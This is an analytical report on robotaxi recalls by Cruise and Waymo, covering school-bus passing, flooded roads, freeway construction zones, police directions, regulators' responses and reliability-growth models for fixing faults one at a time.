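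Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible reasons for the braking. The software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind. A road user could come so close that the sensors measured it less precisely. Or the software could react to a supposed danger ahead, unrelated to the road user behind. These are at least three different faults, and fixing one would not fix the others.

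This recall changed nothing on the cars, because Cruise had already made the relevant updates to perception, prediction and planning during 2023 and the pause that followed. NHTSA asked Cruise to file a recall based on those updates so that the investigation could close. Cruise agreed but disputed NHTSA's conclusion, saying that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. It said the updates had "significantly reduced" the risk, whereas it had said the left turn and bus failures would not recur.

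### Two ways to read the record

On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. It cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the business. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to Wessling (2024), in *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*. Cruise had resumed driving with safety drivers in May but never reopened its driverless service.

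The remedies therefore had little time to prove themselves on driverless cars.

| Recalled behaviour | Remedy installed | Driverless service afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking in a left turn | July 2022 | Almost 16 months |
| Late braking behind an articulated bus | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Pulling over after hitting a pedestrian | By November 2023, on supervised cars only | None |
| Unexpected hard braking | In stages, from 2023 to May 2024 | Less than 10 months for the earliest updates, none for the last |

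Cruise's record could be read as evidence that fixing failures one at a time doesn't work. The company updated its software after the left-turn crash and again after the bus crash, but its worst crash still followed. The four recalls also left out some failures, including an August 2023 collision with a fire truck that injured a passenger. Prediction was at least part of the problem in the left-turn crash, the bus crash and the hard braking. Among the factors that contributed to the dragging, Exponent listed the software's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter the car's lane. An engineer might reasonably conclude that Cruise kept fixing individual cases of a general weakness in anticipating unusual movement.

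But none of the recalls shows an earlier remedy failing. The bus fault did not exist when Cruise fixed the left turn, and the dragging resulted mainly from the car misjudging where the impact occurred and from a bad map. Showing that the repairs were failing would require repeats of the recalled failures, or a steady rate of new failures over many more miles. Cruise had no known repeats and drove too few miles to measure such a rate.

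The other reading, that Cruise stopped too early for anyone to tell whether its cars would become reliable, is closer to the truth and fits GM's commercial reasons for leaving. But the stop also had to do with safety, as unsafe driving was one of the DMV's two grounds for the suspension. Stopping early is also no reason to think that the cars would have become reliable with more time.

A company that repairs faults only after they cause failures has to keep its cars on the road long enough to find the rare ones, but some of those faults can injure someone badly enough to force the cars off the road first. The fault that led to the dragging had been in Cruise's driverless software for almost two years before it hurt anyone.

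## Why did Waymo cars keep passing stopped school buses after the fix?

Cruise's cars drove too few miles after each recall to show whether the remedy had worked. Waymo's school bus recall is a better test, because its cars kept driving and encountered school buses every school day. Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025. Two weeks later, one of its cars passed a stopped bus in Austin, Texas, and others did the same over the winter.

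An American school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children where the driver can see them. Drivers approaching the bus must stop and wait until the signals are off, and on an undivided road this applies in both directions.

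The incident that caught NHTSA's attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. The car stopped, then steered around the bus's front corner, crossed in front of it and drove away along its left side. The car passed the crossing control arm, near students who were getting off, and then the stop arm.

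NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. It knew of only this one incident, from a media report, but considered earlier ones highly likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Waymo's recall report also dates the first known event to 22 September. However, it describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and says Waymo's own monitoring found the event, so the event may have involved a different car.

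### A conflict between two rules

Waymo traced the behaviour to two rules in its software. One keeps a car still while a school bus has its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The other makes a car move when it is blocking a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or school bus. The rules should rarely conflict over the same bus, because a bus that is loading children has to stay stopped, so a car waiting for it can't be holding it up.

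But whether a car is in the bus's way depends on what the software expects the bus to do next. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed the method for predicting what other road users intend. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September, and from then on an encounter with a stopped bus could go wrong in four steps:

1. The car slowed or stopped for the bus, as it should.
2. The new prediction method led the software to classify the car as impeding the bus, or another priority vehicle.
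3. The rule about priority vehicles then called for the car to move out of the way.
4. The software put that rule ahead of the one about staying still, and the car drove on with the stop arm still out.

Waymo did not say what the new method predicted. Presumably it predicted that the bus would pull out sooner than the old method did, or along a different path. The rule about priority vehicles predated the August release, but Waymo said it had not caused this behaviour before. The wrong order of precedence had probably been in the software for some time and did no harm until the predictions changed. This makes the failure a regression, meaning that a software change broke behaviour that used to be correct.

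Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while analysing a rise in how often the cars passed buses with the stop arm out. On 30 October a safety committee decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. It reached all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. With the hotfix, the rule about impeding other vehicles no longer takes precedence over staying stopped for a bus. The same release included other improvements to driving around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

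Waymo could have corrected the prediction instead, but changing which rule takes precedence is the broader fix because it works no matter which mistaken prediction triggers the other rule. But it helps only if the software detects that the bus's signals are active, because otherwise the rule to stay stopped doesn't apply.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. It knew of no collisions.

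### Austin's count

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Austin ISD (2025) told Waymo in a letter on 20 November that its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 times a week. In one recording, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

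At least seven of the 19 are therefore missing from Waymo's 12, and possibly more, since Waymo did not say that its 12 all came from Austin. Waymo may not have finished reviewing some of the missing ones when it filed its report three weeks later. Any it had reviewed must have had a cause other than the recalled fault. The same is true of any that happened before the August release spread in mid-September, because according to Waymo the fault did not appear until then.

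Five of the 19 violations came after a letter of 5 November in which, according to the district, Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were not working. But installation ran from 5 to 17 November, so some of the cars in those five violations may still have been running the old software.

The old software cannot explain the later incidents. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation as of 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). In one case, the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed, according to a statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. By mid-January the district's total was 24.

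There were five violations in the eight weeks after the district's letter, but Thanksgiving and the winter break left only about five weeks of school in that period. The rate was therefore about one a week, down from 1.5. If the underlying rate had not changed, there would still have been roughly a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer violations in that time. The district's figures up to January are consistent with anything from no improvement to a large one.

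### Waymo's refusal to stop at school hours

In its letter, the district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee they would obey the law. This would have been a scope restriction, like the one Waymo later imposed because of flooded roads. Four days after the letter, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or would stop driving at those times, and whether it planned to file a recall for its software fix.

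Waymo filed the recall but kept operating its cars. A district official said Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that when Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said its recent fixes were sufficient and its cars now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers.

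Human drivers in Austin set a low standard. The district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from at least 10,000 before it worked with the camera company, a fall it attributes to fewer repeat offenders. But Waymo's cars committed 24 violations in about half a school year, or about 1 in 150 of the roughly 3,500 that all drivers together would have committed in that time. To match the average driver's record, Waymo's cars would have had to make up about 1 in 150 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. This seems a high share for a robotaxi service, even one whose cars drive for much of the day.

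Most of those 24 violations happened before the update was complete, so the comparison could be unfair to the repaired cars. Counting only the five after the district's letter gives a share of about 1 in 200, which is not much better. Waymo may have based its claim on national figures, which could make the cars look better. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week nationwide (Education Week, 2026). But those encounters may include buses that didn't have the stop arm out, and Waymo's statement included neither a failure rate nor a human rate for comparison.

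In early December the district lent Waymo its parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. A parking lot has little of the traffic that might trigger the rule about impeding other vehicles, but it is a good place to record how the lights and arms of different buses appear in a car's sensor data. Waymo may therefore have suspected by then that its cars had trouble recognising the signals, a problem the hotfix could not solve.

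Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said that another two or three violations followed the session. He said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and some did not stop at all. The recall covered cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus when they set off again, so it included cars that stop and then go but not cars that never slow down.

### The remote agent's answer

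Reordering the two rules could not have fixed the cause of a violation on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, had begun looking into the Austin incidents and reconstructed this one partly from video. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

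At about 7:55 am, in clear daylight, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty oncoming Waymo car, in the left eastbound lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

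The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, a fourth car passed the bus, this time in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by humans, and none crashed.

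This failure appears to have had a different cause from the recalled one, although in both cases a car stopped for a school bus and then set off too early. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software had treated the car as being in the bus's way. The software could not determine whether the bus's signals were active, and a human agent wrongly answered that they were not. The November hotfix keeps the car stopped for a bus with active signals, so it did not apply once the software treated the signals as inactive.

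The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave that answer. Four cars had already passed the bus, which may have made it look as though the signals were off. The design let one person's answer set a safely stopped car moving. Koopman had criticised Cruise's car for moving off after a collision without waiting for human advice, but Waymo's car did wait and was given the wrong advice.

Preventing a repeat would require a different kind of change. Waymo could train its agents better or require a second person to confirm a "No". It could also program the cars to stay still whenever their sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent answers. This would cover more situations, but it would not help when the sensors miss the arm, and it could leave a car waiting beside a parked bus whose broken arm is stuck out.

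In a letter of 3 December, NHTSA (2025) had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, including the criteria by which an agent may decide that a car can proceed. Waymo's reply was due by 20 January, eight days after the car on East Oltorf Street passed the bus.

On 14 January, another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus that was on a special-needs route. The NTSB has not said what caused that violation. In March 2026 it was still working out the probable cause of both incidents and similar earlier ones, and its investigation was still open in November.

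### The recall query

NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation when it opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026. It will use the query to assess the remedy and look for the causes of the incidents that followed. Like the recall, the query covers cars with the fifth-generation system, but somewhat fewer, presumably because Waymo had retired some. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the remedy, but it has not published the total, which is confidential according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the agency's opening document.

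The published counts differ because they cover different things.

| Count | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Waymo | Citations it linked to the recalled fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| 19 | Austin ISD | Violations from the start of the school year to 20 November 2025 |
| 20 | Austin ISD, reported by CBS News | Citations up to 1 December 2025 |
| 24 | Austin ISD, reported by School Transportation News | Violations up to mid-January 2026 |
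| 8 | NHTSA, reported by Bot Mutiny | Austin citations listed when the recall query opened |

Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That article and others from November 2026 still gave Austin's figure as 19, which was then a year old. Bot Mutiny could not explain why NHTSA listed only eight Austin citations. They may be the ones that came after the remedy. Of the 24 violations up to mid-January, between five and ten came after it, depending on the exact dates of the five in November.

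Either way, most of Austin's known violations up to January happened before the remedy was complete, the opposite of the pattern NHTSA found. The agency must have counted incidents that happened in later months, happened in other cities or drew no citation. Its definition was broad, covering every alleged case in which a car passed a bus that was loading or unloading, preparing to do so or just finishing, whether or not anyone had issued a ticket.

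A majority of incidents after the remedy also does not mean that failures became more frequent. The recalled fault was active for only about two months, whereas NHTSA opened its query almost a year after the remedy. If the cars passed two buses a week for eight weeks before the remedy and one a week for 17 weeks after it, 17 of the 33 incidents would have followed the remedy even though the rate had halved.

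Better detection probably does not explain why the incidents seemed to continue. Austin's bus cameras were in place well before the August release, so they cannot explain why violations continued there after November. They probably do explain why so many of the known cases come from Austin, since a district without cameras depends on bus drivers to notice and report a passing car. NHTSA's investigation may have brought more incidents to light, but the agency asked about the previous three years, so it should have learned of older cases too.

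The hotfix may also have only partly worked, so that the rule about priority vehicles still sometimes overrides the rule about school buses. No incident after 17 November is publicly known to have had this cause, but the causes of most of them are not public, so this explanation cannot be ruled out.

The best-supported explanation is that several faults produced the same behaviour. The clearest example is the remote agent's mistake. Some cars did not stop at all, and Waymo did not link some of the citations to the recalled fault, which also points to other causes. Waymo's remark that its engineers had been studying an "increased" rate of passing school buses is further evidence, because it suggests that the cars were already passing some buses before the increase. The hotfix may have removed one fault completely and left the others in place.

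Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny could not check this. If true, it is good evidence that something changed, because schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and the opening of the query, and Austin alone would have produced about 20 citations at the winter's rate of one a week. But citations continued until March, four months after the remedy, so later changes probably contributed more to the improvement than the hotfix did. Waymo has not said what those changes were, but they could include new software, different instructions for remote agents, or routes that avoid school buses.

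A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it does not mean the agency has found the remedy inadequate. Waymo said it would answer the agency's questions and favoured further talks on how recalls should work for software that changes over time, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

Such talks could cover whether a remedy has to correct the underlying fault or stop the behaviour. Waymo's recall report first describes the defect as a behaviour, cars setting off again too soon, and only then explains the conflict between the two rules. The car on East Oltorf Street also set off too soon, but for a reason unrelated to that conflict. NHTSA could therefore decide that the remedy was inadequate even if the hotfix completely fixed the fault it was written for.

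## Did Waymo's 2026 fixes for floods, closed freeway lanes and police directions hold?

On 6 November 2026, the day NHTSA opened its query into the school bus remedy, Waymo finished a software update on police directions and made another change meant to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three of its cars drove into closed lanes south of San Francisco. Waymo had recalled its cars for almost the same behaviour in June, so the freeway recalls give fairly direct evidence of whether a remedy worked, while the evidence from the flood and police recalls is much weaker.

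### The flooded road

The flood recall followed a single incident on 20 April 2026, when a Waymo car drove on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas. The car had no passengers, and nobody was hurt, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). Waymo said the car detected water that might be impassable "and proceeded at reduced speed". It described the defect as a car on a faster road possibly slowing for a flooded lane but not stopping.

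The car's perception had therefore worked, at least in part, but the car responded wrongly to an uncertain reading. Water hides the road beneath it, so cameras and lidar cannot easily measure its depth. Most standing water is shallow enough to cross slowly, and a car that stops in a 40 mph lane may be hit from behind. Slowing down is reasonable for a large puddle, but in deep water the car can lose its grip or float. Software that stopped more readily would avoid more floods but also block more roads because of puddles.

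Waymo's interim remedy, a scope restriction, kept the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, but it did not address this trade-off. Waymo also temporarily suspended service in San Antonio and said it was working on "additional software safeguards", TTNews reported. The permanent fix was still in development when NHTSA announced the recall on 12 May, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

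As of May, Waymo had restricted where its cars could drive but had not yet repaired the software. The recall documents from that month cannot show whether Waymo later finished the repair, or whether another car entered floodwater. Even a year without a repeat would be weak evidence about the software if the cars had avoided floods all year. The restriction also depends on Waymo anticipating where the water will be. If a water main burst on a dry day, a car could still encounter a flooded lane while running the same software that was in use in San Antonio.

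### Thirteen entries in the spring

Waymo's first freeway recall lists 13 events in two cities. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo said the cars had not recognised the signs. Its Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

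Those changes did not stop seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area from driving between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction on 18 May. They may never have been able to, because advance notice of a closure can keep a car off a closed ramp but is less help once the car is on the freeway beside a row of cones. On 19 May the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. It cited "these and other events", so the count of 13 may be incomplete.

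Waymo cars drove past flashing lights, signs and cones, and one rider thought they would die, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that in another May incident, police chased a Waymo car carrying a couple as it sped through a construction zone.

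One of the two causes Waymo gave was a failure to recognise the construction zone. A construction zone is harder to recognise than a pole because it isn't a single object. The software has to infer that a lane is closed from cones, signs, parked trucks and an absence of traffic. Freeway cones stand far enough apart for a car to fit between them, so software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle will find a gap it can drive through.

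The other cause was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding "other freeway hazards". Waymo did not name these hazards, but slow traffic ahead is a plausible one. Braking hard at 65 mph risks a collision from behind, and the software would treat the empty lane beyond the cones as a safe way around. A car could then recognise the closure and enter it anyway. The school bus failure was similar, since Waymo traced it to a rule about blocking priority vehicles that overrode the rule about staying stopped.

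According to Waymo, the new software recognised freeway construction zones better and gave them more weight against other hazards. Both changes were needed because a car could fail to recognise a closure, or recognise it and still rank it too low. The software also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in such a zone, which would limit the harm if both of the other changes failed. Outside the software, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had already entered one.

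This remedy was broader than the special treatment of poles in 2024. It addressed recognition, planning and what happens after a mistake, and it applied to construction zones in general. If broad repairs hold better than narrow ones, this one had a good chance of holding.

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July. Both dates could be right if Waymo resumed freeway driving in stages, but Waymo's own filing is the better source for the start date.

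### Back into closed lanes

Waymo recorded entries again in the autumn. According to Rivers, the second freeway recall lists eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury.

That makes 11 events in the 40 days after the remedy, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring, so the behaviour had not gone away. The remedy may still have helped, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period and its fleet had grown since. The number of freeway miles in each period is not public. Several cars entering the same closure also count as several events, although the later entries add little information, as with the two cars that hit the towed pickup. The seven entries on 18 May might amount to one or two independent failures.

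No listed event falls in the 14 weeks between the return to freeways and 1 October, although the autumn's pace would have produced about 27. Waymo may have started its count on 1 October. If the gap is real, the cars may have done little freeway driving at first, or a later software release or new stretches of freeway may have made failures more common.

Waymo responded on 6 November with an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", a phrase Wilkins quotes from the recall report. The wording suggests that the update helped cars avoid known closures but did not make them better at recognising closures. The three cars entered cones on US Route 101 near Burlingame three days later, on 9 November. Cars had now entered closed lanes after each of the three sets of measures Waymo had taken in seven months: operational changes in the spring, new software in June and the November update.

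The Burlingame entries count against the 6 November update only if they happened after it. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates them to 5 November. He also describes a related incident on 6 November, in which a Waymo car tried to pass a police roadblock on Interstate 280. Rivers dates the entries to 9 November, based on the recall documents, and the roadblock incident to 10 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, says both happened "last week", which fits only the later dates, so those are almost certainly right.

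### California's restriction

On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both passenger service and testing. The company could still operate on other streets. According to MyNewsLA, the DMV found that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. The DMV noted that this had happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May.

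The freeway order was much narrower than the 2023 order against Cruise, which suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV had updated its rules on 28 April 2026, adding new enforcement tools, according to a California State Assembly background paper (2026), but it is not clear whether the freeway order relied on them. A narrow order is easier for a regulator to impose quickly, because it doesn't shut down a whole service over a problem confined to one type of road.

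The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo then halted driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country too. These trips had been available in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of Waymo's 13 operating areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas. Waymo called the halt temporary and said it would use the time to evaluate the cars' performance.

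The six-day gap between the state's order and the national halt is odd from an engineering point of view. The order covered only California, but if the cars in Phoenix and Miami ran the same software, they had the same weakness.

Waymo filed the second recall on 19 November without a final remedy. Its interim remedy, as with the flood, was to keep the cars away.

### Was it the old fault?

If the autumn entries came from the fault Waymo recalled in June, the remedy failed. If they came from another fault, the remedy may have worked and exposed how much else could go wrong. The descriptions of the two defects offer some evidence of which happened. The November column below combines Waymo's account in Claims Journal with a phrase quoted by Wilkins, who attributes the phrase to the California DMV but links it to the recall report.

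| | June recall (26E-035) | November recall (26E-086) |
|---|---|---|
| What the car does | Enters and drives "at speed" | Enters and continues driving |
| Where | Freeway construction zones | Closed freeway lanes |
| Flaw in recognition | Fails to recognise the zone | Recognises closed lanes "improperly" |
| Flaw in the response | Puts avoiding other hazards first | Fails to avoid closed lanes |
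| Systems covered | Fifth generation | Fifth and sixth generation |

The November description covers more places than the June one, because a crash or a police operation can close a lane with no construction nearby. But the lanes near Burlingame were closed for construction and marked with cones, so the June description fits those three entries just as well.

The two descriptions of the recognition problem are similar. "Improperly" might cover a car that detects a closure but misjudges which lane it applies to, whereas "failing to recognize" suggests that the car missed it altogether. In both cases, the software had to infer the lane closure from cones and signs and got it wrong.

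The descriptions differ more on the response. In June, Waymo said cars entered a zone because the software ranked another hazard above it. The November phrase describes only the result. Waymo would probably have mentioned the ranking again if it were still at fault, so that part of the June remedy may have worked. The November phrase also omits the words "at speed", perhaps because the cars now slow down inside a closure. This evidence is weak because the November wording comes from short extracts and a company statement.

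Newer hardware cannot be the whole explanation, because according to Wilkins the autumn events involved both generations of the system.

The cars most likely entered closed lanes in October and November because of a fault closely related to the old one. The June software probably enabled the cars to recognise only some kinds of closure, though it may have fixed the ranking problem completely. Outside observers could not distinguish this from an incomplete repair of the original recognition fault. Waymo could do so by running the October and November encounters in simulation with the software from before June. If the old software entered the same lanes for the same reason, the original fault was never fully removed.

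The DMV treated all the entries as one recurring problem without needing to know the answer. Someone working behind the cones would see them the same way.

### Police directions

The other recall filed on 19 November covered manual traffic control and followed the collision in which a car briefly lost sight of the officer directing it. Rivers describes the defect as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Presumably, then, the officer had signalled the car to stop, and it set off again when the signal was out of view.

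Waymo's software apparently discarded an instruction as soon as it could no longer see the person who had given it. Cruise's software had made the opposite mistake with the articulated bus, relying for too long on a prediction about something hidden. Software has to keep some information about things it cannot see, but it is hard to decide for how long. If it discards an officer's signal after a second, a truck passing between them is enough to set the car moving, but if it never discards the signal, the car could wait at the junction long after the officer has left.

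Waymo completed its update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. It said the update would help the cars respond to manual commands at intersections, but not how long a car now remembers a signal or what makes it stop waiting. A few weeks of driving can't show whether the fix works. Waymo mentions one collision in the recall, and people outside the company don't know how often its cars meet an officer directing traffic, so they can't say how many months without another collision would show that the fix had worked.

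A remedy limited to junctions would not cover situations like the roadblock on Interstate 280. It was a traffic break, in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. Police use traffic breaks to clear debris or to slow drivers before they reach a crash. The Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

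None of the changes Waymo had made clearly covered a traffic break. The June software improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The November update was for junctions. Better recognition of closed lanes might not help either, because a traffic break has no cones or signs.

Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first met one in California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car because its driver plainly wanted him to. He takes the traffic break and the hand signals as examples of the same weakness, since both require a driver to understand what an officer wants. Both do call on the same human skill, but the two failures may have had different causes in Waymo's software. The car at the junction had recognized the officer's instruction and then lost it, so a longer memory would have helped.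 It would not have helped the car on the freeway, which may never have treated the weaving police car as an instruction.

### What a scope restriction achieves and costs

A fleet's failures in a given situation equal the number of times its cars meet that situation multiplied by the chance of failure each time. Restricting where or when the cars drive reduces the first number, and repairing the software reduces the second. Suppose the cars meet 200 closed freeway lanes a month and enter 5% of them, or 10. Software that halves the chance of a mistake cuts this to five. Keeping the cars off freeways cuts it to zero, but the 10 monthly entries return when the restriction ends unless the software has improved.

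The main advantage of a restriction is speed. Waymo restricted driving near likely floods on the day of the San Antonio incident, and freeway driving on the day after the seven entries in the Bay Area. The software remedy for freeways took four weeks to reach the first car and six to reach the last. A restriction is also less likely to go wrong, because engineers can keep cars out of the conditions where a fault occurs without understanding the fault.

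How well a driving restriction works depends on how easily Waymo can define the area to avoid. Freeways are mapped and don't move, so a complete ban should prevent nearly every entry. Floods and road closures move, which makes their boundaries harder to draw. With its 6 November update, Waymo apparently tried to reduce the cars' encounters with closed lanes while still letting them use freeways, and the update lasted three days.

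During the first freeway restriction, Waymo sent cars by other routes, which could make trips longer, and people in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow journeys before Waymo offered freeway trips, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Longer trips on ordinary streets also take the cars past more junctions, pedestrians and school buses, so the restriction removes a danger to road crews but adds some exposure to other dangers, though at lower speeds. Nobody has published an estimate of the net effect, but it is probably still favourable because a car in a closed freeway lane can kill several workers at once.

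While driverless cars are kept off freeways, their trips can't show whether new software handles closed freeway lanes or reveal the next fault there. Waymo still gathers experience from more than half a million trips a week on other streets, but little of it concerns freeway closures.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Those cars can seek out roadworks instead of waiting to come across them, and Waymo can build mock closures on a private track. But a test fleet is much smaller than the public one. If it drove a fortieth of the freeway miles and met closures at the ordinary rate, it would need more than four years to encounter what the whole fleet did in 40 days. A good specialist would also take over before the car reached the cones, so engineers would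 have to work out in simulation what the car would have done.

Waymo's history suggests that supervised testing finds these faults slowly. According to Paoletto, its cars had driven on California highways for years before it offered freeway trips to the public in November 2025. The first of the listed Phoenix entries came five months later. That earlier driving may have revealed problems that Waymo fixed without announcing it, but it did not reveal enough to prevent the Phoenix entries.

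This makes it hard for Waymo to convincingly meet the DMV's condition for lifting its restriction. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on freeways. The most persuasive evidence would be months of driverless freeway driving with no entries into closed lanes, but the order prevents Waymo from collecting it in California, and Waymo has stopped collecting it elsewhere. Waymo will have to rely on supervised driving, closed courses and simulation, and the DMV will have to judge whether these predict safety on freeways better than whatever testing Waymo relied on when it returned to them in June.

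## Under what conditions does fixing failures one at a time make a system reliable?

Waymo filed two recalls in 2024, two in 2025 and four in 2026. The rise could mean that repairing failures one at a time isn't working, or it could reflect the fleet's tenfold growth over roughly the same period. A fleet that drives more miles runs into more rare situations even if its software is improving. Whether such repairs can make the cars reliable depends largely on how many faults the software has and how often each one causes a failure.

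Engineers have long asked this question about ordinary software. They use reliability growth models, which estimate or predict how a system's reliability improves with the amount of testing (National Research Council, *Reliability Growth*, 2015). For a robotaxi fleet, miles on the road take the place of tests.

### A fixed number of faults

Suppose a fault causes an average of r failures per mile, where r is very small, and engineers notice it and remove it completely after its first failure. The chance that it causes no failure in a given mile is 1 − r, so the chance that it causes none in T miles, and is therefore still in the software, is (1 − r)^T. This is very close to e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. A fault that causes one failure per million miles on average has a 37% chance of still being there after the first million miles, but less than a 1% chance after five million.

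As long as the fault survives, it adds r failures per mile. Its expected contribution after T miles is therefore r multiplied by its chance of survival. The expected residual failure rate, R(T), is the sum of these contributions over all the faults:

R(T) = Σ rᵢ e^(−rᵢT)

Here rᵢ is the failure rate of fault number i. Nobody knows these rates in advance, but the sum has an upper limit that does not depend on them. After T miles, a very rare fault contributes little because it hardly ever strikes, and a common one contributes little because engineers have almost certainly removed it. The largest contribution comes from a fault in between. The slope of r e^(−rT), as r varies, is (1 − rT) e^(−rT), which is zero when r = 1/T. A fault that strikes once every T miles therefore contributes the most, 1/(eT), and N faults together can't contribute more than N times that:

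R(T) ≤ N/(eT)

*A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives this bound for software in general. Suppose an ADS starts with 1,000 faults and the fleet drives 200 million miles, about a year's driving for 4,000 busy cars. The residual failure rate is then at most 1,000 / (2.718 × 200 million), or one failure per 540,000 miles. After two billion miles, it is at most one per 5.4 million miles.

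If the number of faults is finite and each fix works, repairing them one at a time will eventually succeed, but it may take a very long time. With 100,000 faults, the bound after 200 million miles is one failure per 5,400 miles, which is too high to be reassuring. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in an ordinary program from its length, because the two rise roughly together. This is little help with a neural network, because its mistakes aren't located in particular lines of code.

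### An endless supply of faults

The bound does not apply if the number of faults is unlimited, as it may be in practice on public roads, but the failure rate can still keep falling.

Faults can be grouped by how often each one causes a failure: about once in a million miles, once in 10 million, once in 100 million and so on. If each group has 3.2 times as many faults as the one before, it causes only 32% as many failures per mile, because each of its faults is ten times rarer. Even with an unlimited number of faults, the combined failure rate is then only about 1.5 times that of the first group. Fixing faults as they appear removes roughly one more group with each tenfold rise in total mileage, which cuts the failure rate to about 32% of what it was.

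The exact version uses a heavy-tailed distribution in which the density of faults with failure rate r is c r^(−1−a). The constant c sets how plentiful faults are overall, and a, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how heavy the tail is. Each group in the example above has 10^a times as many faults as the one before, so a is 0.5. To find the residual failure rate, multiply the density by each fault's expected contribution and add up over all values of r from zero to infinity:

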